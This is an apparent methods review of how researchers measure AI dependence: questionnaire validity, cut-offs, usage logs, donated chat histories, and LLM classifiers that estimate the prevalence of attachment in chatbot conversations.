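Researchers use factor analysis to find out whether items belong together. Exploratory factor analysis looks for groups of items that people tend to answer alike. Confirmatory factor analysis tests a grouping proposed in advance. If one attribute underlies all the answers, the correlation between any two items can be predicted from how strongly each item depends on that attribute. Fit indices summarise how far the actual correlations are from the predicted ones.

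One common index, the CFI, compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated. A perfect score is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The RMSEA measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity. A perfect score is 0, and anything above 0.10 usually counts as poor.

Tiring and İslamoğlu tested a single-factor model of the Turkish Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale with 301 adults. The CFI was 0.819 and the RMSEA 0.178, which by the usual standards is evidence against a single factor. They call this fit "weak to moderate", but conclude that the scale is valid and reliable and that the analysis confirmed its single factor. The chi-square value that the abstract reports for the model doesn't support this conclusion either, because it comes from Bartlett's test, a preliminary check that the items correlate at all.

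The correlations that Tiring and İslamoğlu publish may explain why the model fits badly. The first four items correlate 0.55 with each other on average, and items five to ten correlate 0.72, but the average correlation between the two sets is only 0.39. The scale may therefore measure two related things. A high alpha doesn't rule this out. The average correlation over all 11 items is 0.51, which gives an alpha of 0.92 by the formula above, close to the 0.91 they report.

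They also used the same 301 people for both the exploratory and the confirmatory analysis. This usually makes a model's fit look better than it is, because researchers are testing the model on the data they used to develop it. Yankouskaya and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly splitting their 526 British participants, exploring the structure in one half and testing it in the other. Both analyses supported two factors.

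Good model fit does not establish what the factors are. Satchell and colleagues had planned to accept a single factor for friend addiction if it fitted, but it did not. A seven-factor model came closest to meeting all their criteria, but they chose three factors as more practical, naming them "social rumination", "life disruption" and "affective reactions". In the full sample, the three-factor model had a CFI of 0.94 and an RMSEA of 0.08, a much better fit than that of the Turkish ChatGPT scale. The items fall into a stable pattern, but they describe liking, missing and making time for friends.

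### Comparing groups

Companies will want to compare teenagers with adults, or users in Brazil with users in Japan. For these comparisons to be fair, people with the same level of dependence should give the same answers on average in every group. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and usually test it in three steps. They check that the same items group together in each population, that each item is as strongly related to dependence in one population as in another, and that equally dependent people from different populations agree with each item equally readily.

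A questionnaire often fails at the third step. For example, an office worker whose firm has built its procedures around a chatbot may agree with the item "I would struggle without AI", while an equally dependent pensioner does not. If a company compares the average scores of workers and pensioners anyway, it will report that workers are more dependent, even though the difference comes from their jobs.

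Neither careful translation nor a scale's reputation is enough to rule this out. Harris and colleagues describe an Italian phone scale whose developers checked it against the widely used Smartphone Addiction Scale. That scale was developed with a Korean sample, and Harris and colleagues knew of no study that had validated it with Italian adults.

Responses to a questionnaire may differ even between similar countries. In *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022) gave the six-item Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale to 573 British and 474 American adults. The highest-scoring group of British users averaged above the midpoint on all six symptoms, but the equivalent American group did so on only four. The groups were small, with 68 British and 43 American users, so the difference may be due to chance. The items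 may also work differently in the two countries, which a formal test of invariance could have examined.

The LLM-D12 study recruited only British adults who used an LLM almost daily or depended on one significantly, and its participants were aged 18 to 45. Using the questionnaire to compare British adults with American teenagers, or heavy users with occasional ones, would require new evidence.

### Similar traits

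A dependence score should measure something distinct from anxiety, depression, loneliness or enthusiasm for technology. To test this, researchers measure those traits too. If the dependence score correlates with anxiety as strongly as two anxiety scales correlate with each other, there is no reason to think it measures anything other than anxiety.

Tiring and İslamoğlu compared their scale with only one other, the five-item Artificial Intelligence Dependence Scale. They took a correlation of 0.517 as evidence that the two scales measure similar things, but also used the same pair to argue that the two are distinct. Both can be true, since related attributes can differ. But a sceptic would want to know whether their scale measures something distinct from anxiety or ordinary heavy use, and comparing it with another AI dependence scale does not show that.

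Cheng and colleagues found that British users who counted as addicted under the most lenient rule averaged 26.0 on a depression questionnaire, compared with 15.5 for everyone else. A score of 16 suggests probable depression. They treat such links as evidence that social media addiction is more than normal behaviour. These links could also arise because one of the six symptoms is using social media to escape unpleasant feelings, and depressed people have more of those feelings.

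A better test would compare equally depressed people to see whether those with higher dependence scores have more trouble cutting down. If they don't, the questionnaire adds little to a depression scale. But if dependence makes people depressed, adjusting for depression removes part of the harm the researchers are looking for. They would have to follow people over time or run an experiment to tell which came first.

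### Evidence from outside the questionnaire

Researchers also need evidence beyond agreement with similar questionnaires. Harris and colleagues found that many developers of phone scales had checked them against older phone scales because they had nothing better. If nobody has checked the older scale against real impairment, agreement with it shows only that the two scales would produce similar errors. The correlation of 0.517 between the two AI scales in Turkey has this weakness. Those scales also share only 27% of their variance, so a person who scores high on one may well not score high on the other.

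Some developers instead used the time people spent on their phones. Harris and colleagues object that most of these developers had only people's own estimates of that time, and that long hours aren't necessarily harmful. In the friend-addiction study, the correlation between scores and reported hours with friends ranged from 0.14 to 0.39 at the first sitting. This is evidence that the questionnaire measures something related to friends, but not that it measures a disorder.

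Impairment is a better criterion. Clinicians who do not know a person's score could interview that person about failed attempts to cut down and consequences at work, at school or at home. A partner or parent could answer some of the same questions. To test for dependence on AI in skilled work, researchers could observe how the person copes without it. An outage might serve as a natural test if researchers had already collected scores.

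The sample has to include people with serious problems, or nobody can tell whether high scores identify them. In the Turkish study, 105 of the 301 participants reported zero hours of ChatGPT use, and another 137 reported one hour. Each item's average score was below 2 on a scale that starts at 1. Such a sample may show how ordinary users answer, but it provides very little evidence about people whose use is out of control.

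### Setting a cut-off

Each of the six Bergen items covers one symptom, rated from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"). Cheng and colleagues applied four common cut-off rules to the same answers and showed how much the choice of cut-off matters.

| Rating that counts as a symptom | Symptoms needed | "Addicted" in UK sample | "Addicted" in US sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | All six | 0.7% | 0.2% |
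| 4 or 5 | At least four | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | All six | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | At least four | 15.0% | 11.0% |

In Britain, the most lenient rule classified 86 people as addicts and the strictest classified four. Satchell and colleagues found an even wider gap with friend addiction. They classified 69% of respondents as addicts when the rule required an answer of 3 or higher on at least 19 of the 37 items, but only five people (0.62%) when it required this on all 37. A 3 on their scale meant "neither agree nor disagree", so both rules would classify someone who gave that answer to every item as an addict.

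Cheng and colleagues preferred the most lenient of their four rules. They had no clinical diagnoses to compare it with, so they used a statistical method to sort respondents into low-, medium- and high-scoring groups by their pattern of answers. That rule matched the high group best. But the groups were based on the same six answers as the rule, so the match shows only that two ways of sorting the answers agree, not that anyone in the high group is ill.

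Some of the study's accuracy figures also look mislabelled. Sensitivity is the share of the high group that a rule identifies, and the study reports a sensitivity of 100% for the strictest rule in Britain. But that rule identified only four people, and the high group had 68 members, so the true figure is 6%. The study seems to have swapped sensitivity and positive predictive value, which is the share of the people identified by a rule who belong to the group. With the labels corrected, the lenient rule identified 94% of the high group, and about a quarter of the people it identified were not in that group.

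Even an accurate questionnaire will overestimate how common a rare condition is. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 users are dependent, and that a questionnaire flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It flags 180 dependent users and 490 others. A company using it would report a rate of 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of those flagged would not be dependent.

If the company knows both error rates, it can correct the figure:

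true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here the corrected rate is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. But small errors in the assumed rates change the result a lot. If the company mistakenly put the false-positive rate at 6% instead of 5%, it would get 0.8%. The company has to estimate the questionnaire's error rates by interviewing people much like its own users, which the developers of the AI scales described here have not done.

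### People who call themselves dependent

Milton and colleagues also asked their 290 participants whether they felt dependent on AI chatbots, and 74 of them (26%) agreed. The researchers then compared them with the rest on items from several AI dependence scales. Both groups' overall scores were on the "disagree" side of every scale. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales do not match young people's experience of dependence, and that researchers should rethink them.

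Anderson and Wood found much the same pattern on Instagram, where far more people felt addicted than had symptoms, but drew the opposite conclusion. According to Nature Asia, they think users overestimate their addiction. Neither study seems to have had independent evidence of impairment that could show whether the symptom scale or the users' own judgment was right.

There is a good case against the scales. Several items in Milton's study were about emotional need. The typical dependent participant strongly disagreed with the item about being unable to bear losing access, which is unsurprising if they depended on AI for coursework. One participant wrote that they had relied completely on AI to pass a maths class, and items about feelings would miss that kind of dependence.

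The self-label has problems too. When the researchers asked about dependence, they said it need not be bad and gave the example of people who depend on glasses to see. This was a sensible way to avoid suggesting to participants that dependence is harmful, but some of the 74 may have been reporting a harmless need. This group's typical answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale, which still means disagreement. Their typical answers about losing sleep or interest in other activities were the lowest possible.

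The self-label is also hard to tell apart from enthusiasm. It correlated 0.53 with how often people used chatbots and 0.50 with interest in using them in daily life. The best dependence item, about always needing chatbots to be available, also correlated 0.50 with the self-label. If feeling dependent is as closely related to liking chatbots as to needing them, the self-label cannot be the standard for judging a scale.

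However, the dependence and problematic-use items that distinguished the two groups correlated between 0.39 and 0.50 with the self-label, so people who felt more dependent tended to agree with them more, or at least disagree less strongly. A scale can rank people roughly correctly and still have its cut-off in the wrong place. The researchers had removed overlapping items and changed some response formats to spare participants a long survey, so their results don't show how the full scales would have performed.

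On this evidence, the scales are probably too narrow and the self-label too broad. Researchers could test this by interviewing the 74 and equally heavy users who do not feel dependent, then giving both groups some work to do without AI. If the 74 did no worse than the other group and had no more trouble in their lives, there would be little reason to think the scales should have identified them.

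### What a questionnaire is good for

Some parts of dependence are known only to the person. A company's records may show that someone opened a chatbot at 2 a.m., but not whether they wanted to be asleep. Researchers can ask about these parts directly, with questions such as "In the past month, did you try to use AI less and fail?"

Questionnaires are also useful for comparisons when the errors are likely to be similar on both sides. If a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a chatbot, a scale that overstates dependence may do so about equally in both groups, so the difference between their scores can still be informative. The same applies to comparing one group's scores over several months, as long as respondents continue to understand the items in the same way. A rise in scores after an update would be a good reason to investigate, even if nobody knew how many users were dependent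 beforehand.

Finally, a questionnaire can help researchers decide whom to interview. They should include people with low scores, or they will not learn whom the questionnaire misses. In the example of 10,000 users, though, the questionnaire missed only 20 dependent people among the 9,330 it did not flag. A researcher who interviewed 200 of those 9,330 at random would probably find none of the missed cases, and would need about 1,400 interviews to expect to find three. Researchers can use fewer interviews if they interview more people just below the cut-off, where missed cases are likely to be most common, and weight the results so that those people do not count for more than their share of users.

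## Recording how much and how people use AI

People are the best source on whether they have tried and failed to use AI less, but they are poor at estimating how much they use it. Researchers can check these estimates against logs that a device or service records during use. Phones have kept such logs for years, so most of the evidence comes from research on phones and social media.

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that had collected both logs and self-reports of digital media use in the meta-analysis *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use*. Across 66 comparisons, people's estimates correlated 0.38 with their logs, so the two shared about 14% of their variance. Scores on problematic-use scales correlated only 0.25 with logged use, across 40 comparisons. The researchers could compare the average estimate with the average log in 49 cases, and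 the two were within 5% of each other in only three. The other 46 were split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, so a company could not apply a standard correction to its users' answers.

Almost all of the 66 comparisons were about phones (49) or social media (13), and none was about chatbots. People may remember chatbot use better, because an hour-long conversation is more memorable than 80 glances at a phone. But they may also remember it worse, because AI is now built into search engines, word processors and email programs, and people don't always notice that they are using it.

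### Addiction scales and phone logs

Ellis, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Do smartphone usage scales predict behavior?*, asked 238 iPhone owners to complete ten scales for phone use, attachment or addiction and to copy out a week of records from Apple's Screen Time. Scores on the scales correlated with logged time at between 0.21 and 0.40. A single question about how long people spent on their phones each day correlated more strongly, at 0.48. The researchers also sorted participants into heavy and light users, once by the logs and once by the scales. Of the 92 people classed as heavy users by the logs, only 52 were classed the same way by the scales.

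This is a serious problem for studies that use an addiction score as a substitute for measuring use. It is less of a problem when the scales are used to measure dependence, because a measure of dependence should not simply track hours. But developers rarely state in advance how strongly they expect scores to correlate with use, and without that prediction they can explain away almost any result.

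Geyer, Carbonell and colleagues (2021), in *Absence of Objective Differences between Self-Identified Addicted and Healthy Smartphone Users?*, asked Spanish students whether their phone use was healthy, problematic or addicted, and collected five days of records from 131 Android users. The groups did not differ significantly in time on the phone, number of pickups or number of apps.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because only 11 students called themselves addicted, and students' use varied so much that comparing those 11 with the 54 "healthy" users would probably have missed a difference of an hour a day. The paper also reports that students' descriptions of their use correlated 0.25 with logged time, which is hard to reconcile with no difference at all. The two addiction scales in the study had a lower correlation with logged time, at 0.16 each.

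The choice of measure also changes how closely phone use seems linked to mental health. In *Quantifying Smartphone "Use"*, Shaw, Ellis and colleagues (2020) gave 199 iPhone owners an addiction scale, asked them to estimate their use, and collected their phone usage logs. They correlated each measure with scores for anxiety, depression and stress.

| Measure | Anxiety | Depression | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
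| Smartphone addiction scale | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Estimated screen time | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Logged screen time | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Logged pickups | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

A researcher who called all four measures "smartphone use" could report either a moderate or a weak link with depression in the same people, depending on which measure they chose. The 50 participants who scored above the clinical cut-offs for both anxiety and depression averaged 4.7 hours a day on their phones, compared with 4.4 hours for the 124 who were below both cut-offs. This difference could easily be due to chance.

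Shaw and colleagues conclude that worrying about phone use matters more for mental health than the use itself. They point out that someone who agrees with an item about repeatedly failing to cut down is judging their use, not measuring it. But the judgment may be correct, and failing to cut down is one of the main things a dependence questionnaire should cover. The addiction scale may correlate more strongly with distress than hours of use do because it reflects a loss of control that hours don't measure, or because anxious people judge themselves harshly on any questionnaire. To tell which, researchers need a record of what people did when they tried to cut down.

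### Random error and error that depends on mood

Some errors in reported use are random. One person guesses too high and another too low, for reasons unrelated to anything the researchers are studying. Such errors weaken correlations. If the outcome is measured perfectly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variance in people's reports that reflects real differences in use. Suppose that chatbot use really correlates 0.30 with poor sleep, and that the reliability of reported use is 0.50. Researchers will then observe a correlation of 0.30 × 0.71 = 0.21, and they will need about twice as many participants to detect it.

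The loss may be greater for phones. If logs were perfect and all the errors in people's estimates were random, the pooled correlation of 0.38 between estimates and logs would mean the estimates had a reliability of 0.38² = 0.14. A true correlation of 0.30 between phone use and a harm would then appear as 0.11, which a small study could easily miss.

Errors that depend on mood are more misleading because they can create a correlation where none exists. Suppose chatbot users fall into four groups of equal size, and people in a low mood overestimate their use by an hour a day, perhaps because they feel guilty about it.

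| Group | Actual hours a day | Reported hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Good mood, light use | 1 | 1 |
| Good mood, heavy use | 3 | 3 |
| Low mood, light use | 1 | 2 |
| Low mood, heavy use | 3 | 4 |

People actually use AI for an average of two hours regardless of mood, so the true correlation between use and low mood is zero. But people in a good mood report an average of two hours and people in a low mood report three, and the correlation between reported use and low mood is 0.45. Recruiting more participants would not remove this error and would make the researchers more confident in a false result.

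There is some evidence that people make such errors. *Real-world adolescent smartphone use is associated with improvements in mood* cites research in which people with lower well-being overestimated their phone and social media use. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared self-reports from 495 adolescents with records from a tracking app. Their estimates of their use over the past year were linked to internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, while logged use was not. But the link was tiny (a coefficient of 0.05), and both measures were linked about equally to externalizing symptoms, such as aggression. In the study by Shaw and colleagues, estimated screen time correlated slightly more strongly with distress than logged screen time did, but chance could explain the difference.

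According to *Improving Measurement*, heavy internet users tend to underestimate their time online and light users tend to overestimate it. If the same is true of AI, a survey that asks people how much they use it will make heavy and light users look more alike than they are.

### What logs miss

Logs avoid errors of memory but can miss some use. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes an early study in which 49 students reported spending an average of 145 minutes a day on Facebook, while software on their computers recorded 26 minutes. The students may well have overestimated, but the software did not record what they did on their phones, so it is unclear by how much.

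The same problem is likely to be worse with AI. A person may use one company's chatbot on a work laptop, another's on their phone and a companion app on a tablet, and each company records only the use of its own product. If this person deleted the companion app and had the same late-night conversations with a general chatbot, the companion company would record a user who had quit and the chatbot company a new customer. The phone's log would cover both apps if they were on the phone, but it would miss use on the laptop and show only how long each app was open.

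The data researchers can collect also depends on the phone. *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children* explains that Android phones keep timestamped records that researchers can turn into sessions and glances. Apple restricts access to detailed data, so studies of iPhones often rely on participants' screenshots of their Screen Time summaries. Some research tools repeatedly take screenshots while a person uses a device. These screenshots could show AI use inside any program, but they would also capture bank statements and messages from friends.

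Accounts also don't always match people one to one. Ten employees who share an account look like one extremely heavy user, while someone with separate accounts for work and home looks like two moderate users. Researchers should ask participants which accounts are for work.

Parry and colleagues warn that some logs count background activity as active use. To exclude idle time, Geyer and colleagues removed any uninterrupted stretch of 90 minutes or more in a single app, assuming the student had left the phone on. For AI, a rule like this could delete a two-hour voice conversation with a companion, which is the kind of session a study of dependence should keep. It would be better to count how many messages a user types and how many times they speak.

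Time is an even less useful measure when people use agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A programmer may spend two minutes giving a coding agent one instruction at 6 p.m. and then go home while the agent works until midnight. The service would record six hours of activity. Logs should therefore record a person's actions separately from what software does for them. Researchers should still keep the agent's hours, because they may matter more than the programmer's two minutes in a study of whether programmers are losing their skills.

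Even a perfect count of hours would not show whether a person had lost control. Yet in *Objective screen time and smartphone addiction symptoms in defining risky smartphone use*, Bakar Kahraman and Yeni Elbay (2026) counted six or more hours of screen time a day towards their definition of risky use. A similar rule for AI would flag people who have to use it all day at work and miss people whose sessions are short but who keep relapsing.

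### Records that may reveal more than hours

How often people use AI may be more informative than how long they spend on it. Two people may each spend an hour a day with a chatbot, one in a single evening conversation and the other in 60 one-minute exchanges during meetings and meals. The second person has more opportunities to neglect something else. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, people who reported using chatbots more often were more likely to feel dependent on them. The evidence from phone logs is mixed. Geyer and colleagues found no link between how often people picked up their phones and feeling addicted, but they cite a study by Lin and colleagues in which both the number of daily uses and its trend over time were associated with smartphone addiction.

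It helps to look at what people use AI for, because rising use is not necessarily a sign of tolerance. *Measuring Smartphone Use* (Wenz, Keusch and Bach, 2024) treats the amount of use, its variety and the activities involved as separate dimensions. There is little reason to worry if a person's use doubles because they have started to use a chatbot for cooking and tax returns, but more reason if it doubles while they keep having the same conversation about an ex-partner.

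Night use is also ambiguous. A nurse who talks to a chatbot at 3 a.m. during a night shift would have been awake anyway. To identify a problem, researchers would need to know when each participant meant to be asleep and count activity during those hours.

Failed attempts to cut down are the most direct evidence of poor control in a log. A service can record that a user deleted their account and then restored it, or cancelled a subscription and renewed it a week later. Time limits that users set for themselves are especially useful because they record an intention before the behaviour. If someone sets a 30-minute limit and overrides it on 12 of the next 14 evenings, researchers can see that the limit is not working without relying on that person's memory.

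These records can mislead too. People reinstall apps because they have bought a new phone, and renew subscriptions because they have a report to write. Someone who has given up trying to cut down leaves no failed attempts in the log, so they may look healthier than someone who is still trying. Nobody has yet shown that any of these patterns identifies AI dependence. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with the results of clinical interviews, as they would for a questionnaire.

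Researchers also need to record for long enough. Ellis and colleagues cite evidence that five days are enough to capture a typical week of phone use, and two days to capture how often people pick up their phones. AI use may be less regular, since a student might spend ten hours with a chatbot before a deadline and none the following week. Recording for several weeks would be safer, particularly for detecting a trend.

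### Who donates their conversations

Researchers outside AI companies can get detailed records by asking users to export and donate their chat histories. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) did this with Character.AI users. Of the 1,131 American adults who completed the survey, 237 also donated chats, totaling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

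The estimated share of people using the service for companionship depended on how it was measured. When asked to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% of participants chose companionship. But 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with chatbots, and 92.9% of participants who donated conversations shared at least one that a language model classified as companionship. A donor could easily count towards this last figure, because donors shared about 20 sessions each and a single affectionate role-play was enough. The paper also reports that only 47.8% of people who chose another main reason had such a conversation. That is consistent with the 92.9% only if most donors had chosen companionship, which is unlikely because people who chose it were no more likely to donate.

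Companionship use was associated with lower well-being on all three measures. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being in the full sample, but not among donors. The researchers measured intensity with a questionnaire even when they analysed the donated chats. Only one of its seven items asked about time spent, while others asked whether people were proud of using chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of logged use, despite its nearly half a million messages. Zhang and colleagues caution that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, although the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a notice from the university's AI institute, suggests that companions cause harm.

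The donors were not typical of the participants. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, shows that people were more likely to donate if they were single, had used the service for longer or disclosed more to chatbots. They were less likely to donate if they had higher well-being or used chatbots more intensively. (The supplement's text says donors used chatbots more intensively, but its table shows the opposite.) To donate, participants had to install a browser extension, export their chats and upload the file, for which they received $20. They chose which conversations to share and could redact parts of them.

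The survey was open only to users who had talked to at least three different chatbots. This excluded people devoted to a single character, who may be among the service's most attached users.

This kind of selection can greatly change a prevalence figure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are dependent, and 30% of dependent users donate their chats, compared with 15% of the rest. The donors will be 30 dependent users and 135 others, so 18% of donors will be dependent, although the true rate is 10%. If dependent users are instead ashamed of their chats and only 7.5% of them donate, about 5% of donors will be dependent.

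Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for selection with a two-stage Heckman model. In the first stage, researchers use information they have about every participant to estimate each one's chance of donating. In the second, they analyse only the donors and add a term that allows for unmeasured reasons for donating that are also related to well-being.

The first stage of their Heckman correction used age, gender, relationship status and time on the service. It left out self-disclosure and intensity, although both predicted donation. The correction also works best when the first stage includes a variable that affects whether people donate but is otherwise unrelated to their well-being. All of the first-stage variables also appeared in the second stage as predictors of well-being, so the correction depended heavily on assumptions about how the unmeasured factors were distributed. Researchers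 could solve this problem by randomly offering some participants $10 and others $40, because the payment would affect who donated but should have almost no effect on well-being. This would not correct for the conversations that donors chose to leave out.

### Combining logs, surveys and consent

A company that studies its own users could invite a random sample of account holders to take part and, with their permission, record when and how often they send messages for about six weeks. Because the company already has basic logs for all its users, it can check whether volunteers differ from people who decline. Participants would say which accounts they use for work and which other AI services they use, and could add summaries from their phones. The company would count the activity of agents separately.

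Short, repeated surveys can provide information that the logs lack. On some evenings, participants might answer the question "Did you use AI for longer today than you meant to?" Once a week, they could report whether they had tried to cut down and whether their use had interfered with sleep, work or seeing other people. They would have to remember only a day or a week instead of a year. In the study of 495 adolescents, logged social media use averaged 1.64 hours. Reports collected just after the tracking period averaged 1.63 hours, while reports about the past year averaged 1.44. The shorter period seems to have helped, although some individual reports may still have been too high and others too low.

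Combining survey answers with usage logs is most useful when researchers match the two. If a participant says they meant to stop at 11 p.m. and the log shows messages until 2 a.m., the two together are much stronger evidence of poor control than either alone. Logs also protect against misreporting when people have a reason to give the expected answer, such as after agreeing to give up AI for a week.

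Asking people every few days whether they use AI too much may change how they use it or feel about it. To find out, the company could randomly assign some participants to answer questions only at the beginning and end of the six weeks. If their logged use differed from everyone else's, the repeated questions would be a likely cause.

Users who accept a chatbot's terms of service have not thereby agreed to take part in a study of dependence. Researchers should get separate permission to use message times, to link them to survey answers and to read conversations. Much of the research described here needs only the first two. Participants should be able to withdraw, and the company should promise not to restrict anyone's account because of their answers.

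Conversations need the most protection. Suicidal thoughts came up in 18% of the donated conversations in which Zhang and colleagues found high self-disclosure, and people may also write about partners or relatives who never agreed to be studied. Zhang and colleagues collected no identifying information, which protects privacy but makes it harder to help a donor in danger. Before collecting any chats, researchers should decide whether they will be able to contact donors, who will read the messages and how soon. They should explain these decisions when asking for consent.

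## Detecting signs of dependence in conversations

Outside researchers need users to donate their chats, but an AI company already holds them and can have a language model search millions for signs of dependence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in any week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users and 0.03% of messages show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported this as 1.2 million people developing "a potentially unhealthy bond to a chatbot", based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI does not seem to have published a later figure.

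### From chats to a percentage

A company can produce such an estimate in five steps:

1. Write a rubric that describes which statements or behaviour count as signs, and which do not.
2. Have experts apply the rubric to a set of example conversations.
3. Give the rubric to a language model, compare its labels with the experts', and revise the instructions until the two are close enough. Then have the model classify a large sample of conversations.
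4. Count the users with at least one flagged conversation in the chosen period, and divide by all users active in that period.
5. Correct the result for the classifier's errors.

Pinterest, the image-sharing service, does something similar every day to estimate the share of views that goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that Pinterest starts using a new measure only if the model's labels are close to the majority vote of three human reviewers. Because violations are rare, the system samples more heavily from content that other software rates as risky. It then weights each item based on its chance of selection, so that oversampling risky items does not inflate the estimate.

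An AI company could copy most of this. But someone reading a chat sees only what the user chose to type about their life, whereas a Pinterest reviewer can see the entire image that may break a rule.

### What the rubrics count

OpenAI says its rubric covers signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. That description includes harm, so it is closer to emotional dependence than to attachment. But the published 0.15% is for "heightened" attachment, which may be harmless. The announcement does not include the rubric, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI counted emotional dependence or attachment.

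In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published their full rubrics (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They mainly studied whether conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. They also rated attachment and dependency, on separate scales, as conditions that might make such distortion more likely.

| Level | Attachment | Reliance and dependency |
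|---|---|---|
| None | Treats the AI as a tool, with no emotional bond | Functions normally without it |
| Mild | Enjoys the chats and may call the AI a friend | Checks with it habitually and is uneasy without it, but copes |
| Moderate | Prefers it to people for emotional needs | Has difficulty functioning without it and is distressed when it is unavailable |
| Severe | Has a sense of self or self-worth bound up with it | Cannot function without it and has little or no other support |

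The dependency rubric tells the classifier to consider what happens when the AI is unavailable. It warns that "extensive use does not equal dependency" and rules out long conversations, affectionate language and role-play as evidence. This avoids a fault of the questionnaires, which often count enthusiasm or long hours as symptoms.

The rubric also has weaknesses. Some of its examples of no dependency, such as a person who manages their diabetes well, barely mention how the person uses AI and seem to belong to a different scale. One example of moderate dependency is an anxious user who, when the AI is unavailable, copes with more difficulty by texting their partner or doing breathing exercises. Another rater could reasonably call this dependency mild.

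Nguyen, Li and colleagues separate behaviour from harm in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (November 2026), a study of companion chatbots. They list 14 behaviours relevant to "emotional overreliance", which they define as emotional reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They also list 35 harms, such as distress or loss of confidence, which count only if they are linked to the AI. The researchers applied both lists to 114 chat histories that adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour in 72 histories (63.2%) and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%).

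Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm, so it would be wrong to conclude that 63% of these users relied on AI too much. The behaviour shown by the most users was treating the AI as a genuine companion, and one user was counted for asking it for a story about its life as a spy. The behaviour that occurred most often was talking about one's private life.

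Their lists of behaviours and harms also overlap, with "emotional dependence" on the AI in the first and "dependency" in the second. These labels occurred together 11 times, but this may partly be because annotators gave both to the same statement.

### Messages, conversations and users

The published rates use different units, so they cannot be ranked. The table also includes *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that looked for emotional cues in voice conversations.

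| Study | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT traffic | Heightened attachment in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week | Moderate or severe attachment in 0.28% of conversations, dependency in 0.26% |
| Phang and colleagues | Over 3 million ChatGPT conversations | No prevalence estimate; cues concentrated in a small share of heavy users |
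| Nguyen and colleagues | 114 donated companion chat histories | At least one relevant behaviour in 63.2% of histories |

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so their rates cannot be converted into shares of users. Suppose that a million people have ten conversations each in a week, and that 0.26% of those ten million conversations show signs of dependency. Those 26,000 conversations could come from 26,000 people who each show signs once (2.6% of users), or from 2,600 people who show signs in all ten of their conversations (0.26%).

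Rates also depend on how severe a case must be to count. For the same study, The Decoder reports rates of 1 in 1,200 conversations for attachment and 1 in 2,500 for dependency, apparently counting only severe cases. This dependency rate is less than a sixth of the rate for moderate and severe cases combined.

OpenAI's two figures describe the same traffic, so they can be compared. The share of messages with signs of attachment is a fifth of the share of users with such signs. If these users sent as many messages on average as everyone else, about one in five of their messages contained a sign. If they sent five times as many, about one in 25 did.

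Signs are usually concentrated in a few people. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and found that most rarely or never triggered a given classifier. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few users did so in more than half of their conversations. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, five of the 114 histories contained 61% of the messages that showed a relevant behaviour.

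Errors also multiply when flags on individual messages are used to classify users. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and its errors are independent, then in a week it will wrongly flag about 1% of people who send 100 messages and nearly 10% of those who send 1,000. Heavy users would then look more dependent because they write more, even if the rubric doesn't count heavy use as a sign of dependence. Phang and colleagues warn of this problem in long conversations, because the standard version of their tool counts a conversation if any message in it qualifies. For the ChatGPT traffic, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

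### Checking the classifier

Sharma and colleagues had one person rate 50 English conversations on seven scales, including attachment and dependency. The classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weak evidence of accuracy, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level in all but the severe cases. A one-level error between mild and moderate also changes whether a conversation counts towards the 0.26%.

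To save money, a cheaper model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and only 7.35% of the sample reached the full rubrics. In a separate test, this model discarded 9% of the conversations that the full classifier rated moderate or severe for attachment, dependency or two related conditions. It was also meant to remove purely technical use, so the conversations of a programmer who can no longer code without Claude would probably never reach the dependency rubric, although that programmer may be dependent in the broad sense.

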